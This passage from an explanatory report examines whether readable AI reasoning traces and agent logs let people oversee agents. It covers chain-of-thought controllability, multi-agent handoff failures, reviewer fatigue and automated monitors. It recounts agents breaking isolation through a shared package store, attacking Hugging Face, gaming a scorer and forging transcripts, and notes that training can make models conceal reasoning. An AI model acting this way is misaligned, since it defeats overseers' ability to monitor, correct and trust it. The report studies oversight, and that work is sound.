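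OpenAI's model card for Astra, quoted in The Stack, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. Guan and colleagues had found no material loss of monitorability in earlier reinforcement learning runs, but this did not hold for Astra. Taylor and colleagues write that some properties that support monitoring are weakening faster than UK AISI anticipated.

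### Control over what the reasoning contains

Even if a model has to write out its reasoning, it may be able to control what it writes. Researchers call this controllability, and measure it by instructing the model, for instance, to use a certain style or leave out certain content in its chain of thought. A model that cannot follow such instructions would probably also struggle to disguise its reasoning.

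In March 2026, OpenAI reported that frontier models were surprisingly bad at controlling their written reasoning and called the result good news for monitoring. In two families of open-weight models, larger models did somewhat better, though the gains shrank as size increased. Controllability fell quickly with longer reasoning and with more post-training, the training that comes after a model learns to predict text. This suggested that the usual way of improving reasoning models would also keep their reasoning hard for them to manipulate.

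By November, the evidence was less encouraging. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can both increase controllability. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) adds that controllability increased during reinforcement learning in models of Astra's class. Models trained on the traces of a more controllable model also became more controllable. The March result therefore doesn't describe a permanent feature of reasoning models. Differences in training methods may explain why the later models behaved differently, but the two sets of results don't establish this.

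UK AISI's tests support the same conclusion. According to 凤凰网, recent models were better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but still struggled to do so consistently over tens of thousands of words. The models were explicitly told to leave this content out, so the tests don't measure how often they omit things in ordinary use.

Controllability is also only a rough guide to monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared the two in twelve models. The ability to add content or change style was mostly associated with higher monitorability, while the ability to suppress content was sometimes associated with lower monitorability. A model that can add a requested explanation may be good at following instructions, which could help an overseer. A single controllability score could therefore rise for reasons that have little to do with concealment.

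But harmless-looking training can reduce what models reveal. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less* describes models whose reasoning revealed less after they were trained on mathematical reasoning rewritten in the style of different personas, although nobody trained them to conceal anything. Side tasks that needed a lot of reasoning remained easier to monitor. This fits the distinction between necessity and propensity, because the training seems to have weakened the models' tendency to write things down more than their need to.

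### Rewards that reach the reasoning

Developers can accidentally make a chain of thought less reliable if they reward or penalise what it contains. Suppose a developer wants to discourage shortcuts but mistakenly applies the penalty to the model's written reasoning. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up a shortcut or by no longer mentioning it, so anyone who counts only admitted shortcuts could overestimate the improvement.

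Similar accidents have happened in real training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that some models grading OpenAI's training runs could see the chains of thought. Anthropic had also graded chains of thought by accident. OpenAI presented evidence that the grading had not made its models harder to monitor, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. Such accidents may therefore do little harm, though the effect may depend on how directly the grade responds to what the model admits.

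The obvious remedy is to leave the reasoning alone. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose going further and training models to write more informative reasoning. They observe that ordinary training shapes the chain of thought to produce a good answer, and that what helps the model may not be what a monitor needs. Their method rewards a chain of thought for making the model's own output easier to predict:

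reward = (1/*n*) × [log P(output given its own reasoning) − log(average P(output given each sampled reasoning))]

Here *n* is the length of the output, and all the probabilities also take the prompt into account. Suppose a model answers a question four times, each time writing a chain of thought and then a single-token answer. The first answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.1 after each of the other three. The average is 0.275, so the reward is log(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If the answer had a probability of 0.8 after all four, the reward would be zero, because its own chain of thought would be no more useful than the others for predicting it.

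A model could earn this reward by inventing a private code that predicted its answers, so Anwar and colleagues penalise the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain of thought. They also focus on the least informative chains, because the average can rise while the worst cases stay bad. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model gets no feedback about what a particular monitor would miss.

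In one test, researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to reason more briefly. Its monitorability on difficult science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on a scale of 0 to 4. Their method then recovered 56 per cent of this loss while keeping 80 per cent of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered 24 per cent of the loss and kept about 73 per cent of the reduction. The method also helped monitors better predict unsafe behaviour from the reasoning of models that had not lost monitorability.

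These results are promising, but another language model assigned the scores. It judged whether the text contained all the reasoning needed to reach the output and whether a person could understand it. A complete argument that the scored model made up after choosing its answer could do well on both. Anwar and colleagues report that faithfulness improved along with the scores, which makes this less of a worry. They also say that no training objective can guarantee that a model cannot manipulate its reasoning.

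### When writing becomes optional

A model that could reason silently for longer would still need to write on very long tasks, but each written step could cover more work. On an eight-hour task, a model that could do six minutes' worth of work at a time without writing would have to record something about 80 times. If it could do 40 minutes' worth, 12 times would be enough. These figures are rough, because the estimates come from mathematics and a model may write much more than it has to. Each sentence in the shorter trace could report the result of a long calculation that nobody can inspect, so a reader would find it harder to judge whether it followed from the sentence before.

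At the museum, the second agent wrote that the archive held full-size copies. If it had assumed this without writing it down, the trace would have shown the first agent's deletion and then the command to shrink the catalogue, with nothing in between. A monitor that compared written assumptions with the files would have had no assumption to check. The scaffold's rule against removing the last full-size copy would still have worked, because it depends on the commands and files, not the agent's stated reasons.

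Unwritten steps most weaken the view that a system is readable if its steps are, because understanding how the written steps connect would not reveal the missing ones. People who rely on tested reliability can still check results, but they lose some of the evidence that has made monitors more accurate. This opacity depends at least partly on developers' choices. They can choose designs with low opaque serial depth, avoid grading the reasoning, and measure what their models do without it.

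Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers use an earlier version of a model if monitorability declines during training, or explain their decision if they adopt a design whose reasoning people cannot monitor. They also say a small loss of monitorability might be acceptable if it made a model much better aligned. OpenAI disclosed Astra's decline in monitorability and began offering the model to selected customers. Tomek Korbak, who by then worked at OpenAI, wrote that monitoring the chain of thought had "no good substitute now".

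An overseer can estimate how strongly a clean trace indicates honesty by testing the same model with written reasoning turned off. Suppose a model can produce a consistent false inventory in 70 of 100 trials with written reasoning, but in only 2 of 100 without it. If it then submits an inventory and its trace contains no planning of a false one, the trace is fairly good evidence of honesty, provided that the model has not disguised the planning as something else. If the model instead succeeds in 60 of 100 trials without written reasoning, the same trace is weak evidence, and the museum would do better to count the photographs.

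## Do groups of readable agents behave as their members do?

When one agent does a whole job, a single record can contain what it reads and writes, even if some of its reasoning is never written down. In a team, each agent has its own context, the text that the scaffold gives its model. Information passes from one agent to another only through a channel such as a message or a shared file. An overseer who has read every agent's record still has to work out what information each agent had when it acted.

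*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, calls this problem oversight illegibility. It can arise even when the organisation has a clear log of each agent's actions, because the planning behind a decision is spread across several contexts and handoffs, and no single log holds all of it. The framework distinguishes this from oversight saturation, where agents act faster than people can review. Extra reviewers would help with saturation, but if they divided the logs among themselves, someone would still have to combine what they found.

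### A clear message that leaves something out

In one example from the framework, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney the following week, with two nights in a hotel near the venue. The chatbot tells a separate booking agent that an employee needs flights and accommodation for the conference, for two nights next week, near the venue. This message is accurate but omits the departure airport, the class of travel and the fact that the traveller is a contractor. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually true of the people it books for, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

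Three people could each read one part of this record and find nothing wrong. The contractor's request is ordinary, the chatbot's message repeats it accurately, and the booking agent's assumption is usually right. To see the mistake, a reader has to know who the traveller is and notice that the booking agent lacked that information. This mistake is a small version of what Leveson calls a component interaction accident.

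Reid and colleagues recommend structured handoffs, in which the chatbot fills in a form with fields for the departure airport, destination, date and cabin class. The booking agent finds two fields empty, stops, and has the chatbot ask the contractor. This works for any omission the form's designer anticipated. If the contractor had also asked for a step-free room and the form had no field for it, the booking could have been wrong even with every field complete.

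Agents can also mislead one another without sending a message. AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and a file system. Reid and colleagues recount that in mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file named as if it contained the list, and agents that found the file took it as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. Someone who read only the chat would have missed part of the cause, because the chat didn't show where the file had come from.

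### How often coordination is the cause

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven multi-agent systems in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* and sorted their failures into 14 types. Experts read about 150 traces, and a language model labelled 1,642. Three annotators reached a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

About 32 per cent of the labels describe failures between agents, such as withholding information or failing to ask for clarification. The rest include disobeying the task's specification and checking the result poorly or not at all. But the 32 per cent includes cases where an agent's action didn't match its own reasoning, a mistake an agent can make alone. Those cases account for 13.2 per cent of all labels, and the other failures between agents make up about 19 per cent.

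Even these labels don't show that every step was sound. In the travel example, a reviewer could fairly blame the step where the booking agent guessed when it could have asked. The taxonomy is good evidence that coordination often goes wrong, but it doesn't show how many failures had no bad step that anyone could have found.

The share also depends on which systems researchers study. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) found that 63 per cent of the failures in its sample from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, belonged to types with no counterpart in Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the agents in each of Cemri and colleagues' systems share a workspace and an orchestrator, which directs the other agents. When each agent keeps private information for a different person or organisation, some of the taxonomy's 14 failure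 types disappear and new ones arise.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs and found that poor information sharing was one of the rarest labels. This is somewhat reassuring about handoffs like the travel booking, but annotators can easily overlook an omission because the trace contains no faulty sentence to label.

### A small average and a wide spread

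Researchers can test the effect of an arrangement more directly by running the same model both alone and within the arrangement. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six leading models up to 2,617 questions each in four arrangements. The questions tested for social bias, belief in common misconceptions, sycophancy, and the ability to refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones.

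In the first arrangement, the model answered directly. In the second, called ReAct, it could reason in a loop and use simple tools such as a calculator. The third added a critic, a second copy of the model that reviewed the answer before the first copy revised it. The fourth, map-reduce, split each question into sub-questions and gave each one to a worker that received nothing else. A final call, which also received the original question, then combined the workers' answers.

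Gringras analysed 60,112 answers. The share that counted as safe was 75.9 per cent for direct answers, 75.1 per cent with ReAct, 75.0 per cent with the critic and 68.6 per cent with map-reduce. The choice of scaffold explained only 0.5 per cent of the variation in outcomes, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1 per cent. Yet map-reduce had very different effects on the five models with usable results on sycophancy:

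| Model | Non-sycophantic answers, direct | Non-sycophantic answers, map-reduce | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

The changes for Opus and Llama 4 are 35.6 points apart, but the average hardly changes because the gains and losses cancel out. If a scaffold lowered one model's score from 30 to 13 per cent and raised another's from 30 to 47 per cent, its average effect would be zero. The choice of scaffold would then explain none of the variation by itself, even though each model's score had changed by 17 points.

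The other reason is that each answer is either safe or unsafe, and such outcomes vary a lot even within one model, scaffold and benchmark. If a share *p* of answers is safe, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). About 73.7 per cent of all answers were safe, so the variance is 0.737 × 0.263, or about 0.194. The variance of the four scaffold averages is only about 0.0009, less than half a per cent of that. Even a large effect can look small on this measure. Opus gave a third fewer non-sycophantic answers under map-reduce, yet the difference between the two arrangements accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in whether its answers were sycophantic.

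An organisation needs to know the effect of the specific model and scaffold it uses together, and it can't work this out from the scaffold's average effect or the model's score alone. Opus had the best direct score in the table, but it was behind GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 2 when map-reduce was used.

Map-reduce apparently lowered safety scores partly because information was lost in a handoff. Many of the questions were multiple-choice, and the step that split them up usually left out the answer options. When Gringras restored the options for the workers on 200 questions, Opus's safe answers rose from 157 to 186, close to the 189 it gave when asked directly. Restoring them recovered 40 to 91 per cent of the loss for four models and none for Llama 4. Gringras therefore doesn't treat the lower scores as a simple decline in the models' underlying safety. A person reading the sub-questions one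 at a time could have found them clear and not noticed that the options were missing.

The critic also had larger effects on some types of question than its small average effect suggests. With a critic, the models did 4.1 points better on the misconception questions, but their accuracy on bias questions where the passage contained the answer fell from 84.9 to 67.9 per cent. The study used short questions and copies of a single model, so it is better evidence about reviews and handoffs than about teams working on a long job.

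### Teams of well-behaved agents

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested teams of agents on 12 tasks in two settings closer to a real workplace, a consultancy that proposed business solutions and a software team that built products. The teams achieved the business goals more effectively than single agents but followed specifications for ethical behaviour less well. Judging by the transcripts, the teams did worse on ethics because agents with a narrow part of the problem dropped ethical constraints that applied to the whole, and agents that behaved well failed to correct those that didn't.

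An agent can also behave differently depending on its role. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-5 fully carried out 22.5 per cent of a set of hazardous tasks when working alone and 61.2 per cent when working under a more permissive agent. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) found large differences in outcomes when only the order of the roles changed. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that two agents that are each safe alone can be unsafe together.

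*Aligning AI Teams* (2026), however, suggests that better organisation can close much of the gap that Shen and colleagues found. It attributes the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which agents kept to their own roles and none took responsibility for the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to have a coordinating agent write down safety requirements for the whole system and to give another agent the task of making sure the team met them. Teams with both behaved roughly like a single agent.

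A safety lead might have saved the museum's photographs, because an agent responsible for keeping full-size copies would have had a reason to compare the two jobs. But it would have needed to see both agents' commands, know that full-size copies mattered, and have the authority to block a command.

Some multi-agent arrangements can improve on a single agent. The critic agent in Gringras's study raised the share of non-sycophantic answers by an average of 2.1 percentage points. Gringras also cites Rosser and Foerster, who searched automatically for safer multi-agent scaffolds and reported a 79.4 per cent improvement in safety.

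*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that none of the group studies it reviews, including the one by Shen and colleagues, establishes that the members were perfectly aligned before they interacted. Working in a team may therefore have exposed faults that tests of single agents had missed, rather than created new ones. The difference matters when deciding whether to retrain the model or reorganise the team, but it matters less to an overseer who has only the single-agent tests, because their results would have been too favourable either way.

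### When a team is easier to inspect

Handoffs can also help an overseer. Within one context, a model can carry information from earlier text to later text in its internal activations without writing it down again. Two agents with separate contexts can't do this, so whatever the second learns about the first one's work has to pass through a message or file that the scaffold can record. Agents could in principle still hide signals in ordinary wording. Reid and colleagues suggest having a program paraphrase messages before delivery, which blocks many such signals but not all.

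Typed messages, in which every field has a fixed meaning and format, also let ordinary programs do some of the checking. *Maat* (2026) describes checks for missing fields and for details that change from one handoff to the next. It matches these checks to several of Cemri and colleagues' failure types, but only conceptually, and it doesn't claim that the checks fully solve those problems.

People can often agree on where a team went wrong. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators with software-engineering backgrounds each looked for the earliest point in a trace where a repair could start. All three chose the same point in 73.9 per cent of cases, and at least two did in 95.9 per cent. However, they had practised on similar traces and knew they were looking for a fault. An overseer in ordinary use often has no such warning, since *MAESTRO* (2026) found that failed team runs often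 finish without a clear error signal.

*MAESTRO* also found that language models disagreed about why runs failed. These models saw only the team's final response and the correct answer, so their disagreement supports keeping good logs but doesn't show that logs are hard to interpret.

Even with a central log, investigators may fail to find the cause of a bad outcome. Reid and colleagues give three reasons: the record may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to pick out of a complete record, or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions. They think better record-keeping can deal with the first two. In the third case, investigators can attribute the outcome only to the agents as a group.

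Many organisations avoid these difficulties by keeping their systems simple. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 rarely connected agents deliberately, except in coding tools. When one agent passed a customer's query to a specialist, it included the whole original context, and often only one agent was active at a time. Facts are unlikely to get lost in such a system, but it is less flexible than a larger team of agents.

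### One agent or a well-documented team

Researchers could test the case for teams by giving the same model the same jobs in three setups: a single agent with one long context, a team that exchanges free text and keeps separate logs, and a team with typed messages and one merged log. Reviewers would get equal time for each run. They could do the exercise Reid and colleagues propose, which is to reconstruct what happened, why, what evidence the agents used and where somebody could have intervened. Some runs should contain a wrong step, and others should have sound steps but lose a fact between them, because a merged log may help more with one problem than the other.

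A team of agents may be easier to read than a single agent and still behave worse, so researchers would need to measure both the reviewers' accuracy and how many runs end in harm that nobody caught in time. Suppose 2 per cent of a single agent's runs would cause harm if nobody stepped in, and reviewers miss half of these, so 1 per cent of all runs cause harm. If 4 per cent of a team's runs would cause harm but reviewers miss only a fifth of them, 0.8 per cent of all runs cause harm, and the team is slightly safer under oversight although it misbehaves twice as often. If reviewers miss a third, about 1.3 per cent of the team's runs cause harm, and the single agent is the better choice.

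## What people can do with readable records in practice

Reviewers can judge a record only if they have time to read it. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of agents that carry out long searches, failed runs averaged 65,100 tokens, or roughly 50,000 words. The researchers considered reading each one from end to end "prohibitively slow". At 240 words a minute, one person would need about three and a half hours to read a trace of 50,000 words, and about 87 eight-hour days to read 200 of them.

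Some traces are quicker to judge. In *TRAIL* (2025), annotators took an average of 30 minutes to mark the errors in a trace from an agent working as a general assistant, and 40 minutes for one from an agent repairing software. Four rounds of checking brought the total to about two hours per trace but changed fewer than 6 per cent of the entries, so the annotators had mostly got them right the first time.

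Checking other traces requires research outside the record. When an agent failed to find something on the web, the annotators for *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) had to visit the websites to see whether the information was there. The three annotators spent 23 to 31 hours each and were still uncertain about 15 to 30 per cent of their answers. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people independently inspected every step of long traces and agreed only moderately about which steps were errors, with a kappa of 0.538. These readers knew the runs had failed, an advantage most overseers lack.

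### Finding a wrong step and judging an answer

People can be very good at finding errors in short traces. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) gave 50 people traces of GPT-5's reasoning on problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and logic. The traces averaged about four steps, and the researchers had planted a single error in some. With a plain chain of thought, participants picked the faulty step 95.5 per cent of the time and reported an error in only 7.7 per cent of the sound traces.

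Participants preferred the format in which the model first wrote a plan and then carried it out, but they located only 57.1 per cent of the errors in it and reported errors in 19.2 per cent of the traces that had none. An organisation that let its reviewers choose their favourite format could therefore end up with worse reviews. These percentages are rough because each participant judged only one trace per format for errors. Participants also showed little agreement about which step mattered most, even though the traces were short.

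Missing steps are harder to spot than wrong ones. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave each of 800 people one explanation of a model's moral verdict on a pictured situation. Participants reported an error in 69.0 per cent of the explanations that contained a contradiction and 66.3 per cent of those with an invented detail, but in only 39.4 per cent of those from which the researchers had removed an important premise or inference. They also reported errors in 15.5 per cent of the sound explanations. By the g-mean² formula used for monitors, these readers would score about 0.58 on contradictions and 0.33 on omissions, compared with 0.25 for tossing a coin.

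Omissions were also the most common error in six models' unaltered reasoning. This is a problem for anyone checking handoffs between agents, such as the message that led to the wrong flight booking. Confident wording made readers less likely to report an error, and readers who agreed with the verdict tended to trust the system even when its reasoning was flawed. Park and colleagues chose moral questions as a worst case, because readers have their own opinions and can't look up the answer. People may do better on a question about files on a server.

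Overseers often have to judge whether an answer is right without being able to work it out themselves. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied this situation using difficult questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished secondary school but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

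| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Answer and full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

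Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures are a little more favourable, because readers of the full trace accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones. But the trace did not help them catch mistakes. If people judged 1,000 answers at the same rates and 50 were wrong, they would catch 23 of the wrong answers with or without the trace. With the trace, they would reject about 238 right answers instead of about 376.

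People accepted wrong answers least often when they were shown arguments on both sides, a simple format related to debate. But each group had only 25 people, so the seven-point difference from the group shown only the answer could easily be chance.

### Seeing which steps depend on which

To understand the composite, a reader also has to know how the steps affect one another. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this on grade-school mathematics problems. They removed one sentence from a model's reasoning and had the model regenerate a later sentence, with no randomness. If the later sentence's meaning changed, it depended on the removed one.

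Eighty people answered 50 questions by picking the sentence that mattered from four options. They were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Nobody scored above 48 per cent, and people who took longer over a question did no better on it. On half the questions, most participants chose the same option, but that option was correct only 40 per cent of the time.

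One of the questions helps explain the low scores. In it, a model working out how far a runner sprints each week writes that each sprint is 60 metres. The correct option was a remark about breaking the problem down step by step, and removing it changed what the model wrote next. An earlier sentence giving the same distance looks like the obvious choice, but removing it made no difference, presumably because the problem itself also gives the distance.

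The low scores therefore reflect people's failure to predict what would happen if the text were different, and aren't evidence that they misunderstood the arithmetic. Beisbart's super-scientist Susan might also fail to predict this after checking every step. A reviewer who blames a failure on the sentence that looks responsible may well correct the wrong thing. It would be safer to remove the sentence and run the agent again, as Levy and colleagues did. Their results come from two open models on easy problems, and readers did better with DeepSeek-R1 (37.8 per cent) than with Qwen-3 (20.9 per cent).

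### Reviewing at an agent's pace

Participants in these experiments read short texts and had little else to do. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people who oversee agents at work face much harder conditions. The overseer is often also the agent's user, who has to get a job done while following plans, tool calls and reasoning that appear faster than anyone can review them. The agent repeatedly asks for permission to continue, and after enough requests many users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues call this approval fatigue.

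The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operators get less practice, so they are least prepared when they have to intervene. The research institute Data & Society (2026) writes in a primer on oversight that failures are a normal part of how agents work and become harder to notice as the system gets more seamless.

Careless approvals can also affect later models. If developers treat approval as a sign of success, training may favour plans that are easy to skim and summaries that sound confident. Reviewers would then approve even more with less thought. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk but have not measured it. Much of their other evidence comes from essay writing, users' own accounts and older forms of automation, so it doesn't establish how quickly people get worse at reviewing agents.

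Mitchell and colleagues propose several remedies that would let an organisation measure how well its reviewers catch errors. One is to plant known errors, called canaries, among the agent's requests. If the museum planted 20 bad commands in a month and the curator approved eight, it could estimate that the curator misses roughly 40 per cent of such commands. The museum could respond with breaks, training or a second reviewer. Under other remedies, reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's, or approve a finished batch of related changes together. A batch would have helped at the museum if it had included both agents' work. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers is also a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems that slow them down.

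One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as they happen. They accept that better tools and records would help, but doubt that any interface can make up for a reviewer who is exhausted or no longer knows how to do the job.

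### When a model reads the traces

The usual solution is to have a model read everything and show people only what it flags. According to miclchen's *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, OpenAI has monitored about 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic this way. GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed each session within 30 minutes of it ending, with access to all the reasoning, messages and tool calls. It sorted problems by type and severity and passed them to safety and security staff. Over five months it covered tens of millions of runs, more than any group of people could have read.

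*SearchAuditor* used a model more cautiously. Claude Opus 4.6 suggested where the errors might be in each failed run, and human annotators checked every suggestion against the trace and could move, relabel or reject it. This saves a lot of reading, but annotators who begin with the model's suggestions may not look much for other errors.

Someone who opens a flagged trace can know as much about it as any other reader, but they know only that the monitor did not flag the rest. Nobody has read most of these traces, so Hardwig's chain of trust has to end with tests of the monitor. This shifts the problem from the traces to the monitor, where it is easier to deal with, because a monitor does much the same job every time and its developers can test it on traces with known faults.

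Checking a monitor by reading the traces it has cleared is slow. If a reader picks 60 cleared traces of 50,000 words at random, reading them takes 26 working days. Finding nothing wrong gives fair confidence only that fewer than one cleared trace in 20 contains misbehaviour. To have the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, the reader would need about 3,000 clean traces and nearly six years. Testing the monitor with planted faults is quicker, but it measures only how well the monitor finds the kinds of fault somebody thought to plant.

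The monitor may also have the same weaknesses as the people it replaces. When Park and colleagues gave models the same explanations, the models caught contradictions and inventions with high accuracy but detected omissions far less reliably. A person who reads only what the models flag would probably never see the omissions they missed.

### Reconstructing an incident

Investigators usually have more time than a reviewer who must approve the next command. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days that three researchers spent at OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks about exploiting software flaws. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to leave messages in a shared store of software packages. The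 investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board.

The investigators used these records to work out that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They identified the agent that started the board and another that assigned work to hundreds of others. They also found a likely motive, which a list of network connections would hardly have revealed. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

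METR estimated how complete the records were by picking 100 messages at random and searching the transcripts for the actions that produced them. The transcripts seemed to contain a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. Resets had removed small parts of many transcripts. Individual actions had no timestamps, so the investigators reconstructed approximate ones and checked the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. They never learned why a large number of agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

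Some of the records were also false. Tool calls are normally the most dependable part of a trace, but the agents had developed a way to make the transcript show one command while a different one ran. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts. All were small, obvious tests, though METR couldn't rule out subtler cases. A scaffold therefore has to keep its log where the agents can't alter what goes into it.

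The investigators couldn't query the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They could read what its agents had done, but they couldn't rerun the agents with one message removed, for example, to see whether they would still have joined the attack.

The investigators also could not read most of the material themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at an average of only one million tokens, reading all 1,300 would have taken one person about 40 working years. The investigators therefore relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, and spent roughly $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, but one agent missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

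The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the models in the attack, accounting for about 5 per cent of the agents. METR noticed no deliberate lies in the model's analysis but wasn't confident that it would have detected them. Even so, METR considered a similar investigation without AI completely infeasible in the time available.

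The AI Security Institute had warned about this part of oversight two months before the attack. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on interviews with 25 experts and concluded that the properties oversight relies on are likely to erode unless developers act. For example, current systems keep their memories in text, but future ones may store them as vectors or keep changing their weights while in use. Investigators could then have a complete log they couldn't read.

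Taylor lists incident response, logging and reproducibility among the neglected areas of research. The report advises developers to keep detailed enough logs to reproduce worrying behaviour as well as investigate it. Such logs would have helped METR, which had the text but not the model. The AI Security Institute also says that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems, so its warning is mainly about the future. It adds that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely measure many of the properties involved.

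### Noticing, understanding, stepping in and answering

Readable records help people notice a problem when the trace is short or a monitor knows what to look for, but they don't ensure that anyone notices in time. OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, yet they could still set up new ones in July. Writing in November, O'Keefe and Winter describe another attack in May, on the software service RubyGems, which independent researchers had only recently traced to OpenAI's agents.

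The records were most useful for understanding when investigators could compare many of them and ask the developer's staff questions. Even then, investigators could misunderstand a readable word. METR's investigators first took "PHASEONE", which appeared throughout the messages, for a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name. No single message explained the word, though nobody had hidden its meaning.

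Stepping in depends more on speed than on understanding the record well. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal unrelated data, and by that afternoon another could run its own code on them. Hugging Face, the target of the attack, reports that it had to cut off access itself on 13 July. A monitor that starts reading after a session ends can't stop anything in that session. Article 14 requires a stop button or something similar, but a person needs a warning before they can use it. Automatically blocking an action until someone has checked it gives people more time.

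People also need records to answer for the outcome. O'Keefe and Winter argue that AI which people cannot monitor undermines accountability, and that developers should not make AI more capable in ways that reduce people's ability to scrutinise it. The July attack supports their argument. If the agents had not written out their reasoning, investigators would still have had the agents' messages and commands, but would have found it harder to tell a deliberate attack from a misunderstanding of the task.

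Records alone do not make anyone accountable for what happened. OpenAI published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings. METR did not see that account before publication or check its claims, and OpenAI decided which dates METR could investigate. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that American state laws require developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep.

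*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that this evidence include the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. It notes that current reporting relies largely on public data, which leaves out chains of thought and browsing histories. If the law required developers to keep these records and let independent investigators run the model involved, a developer would find it harder to accept responsibility only in general terms, because people outside the company could better establish what it was responsible for.
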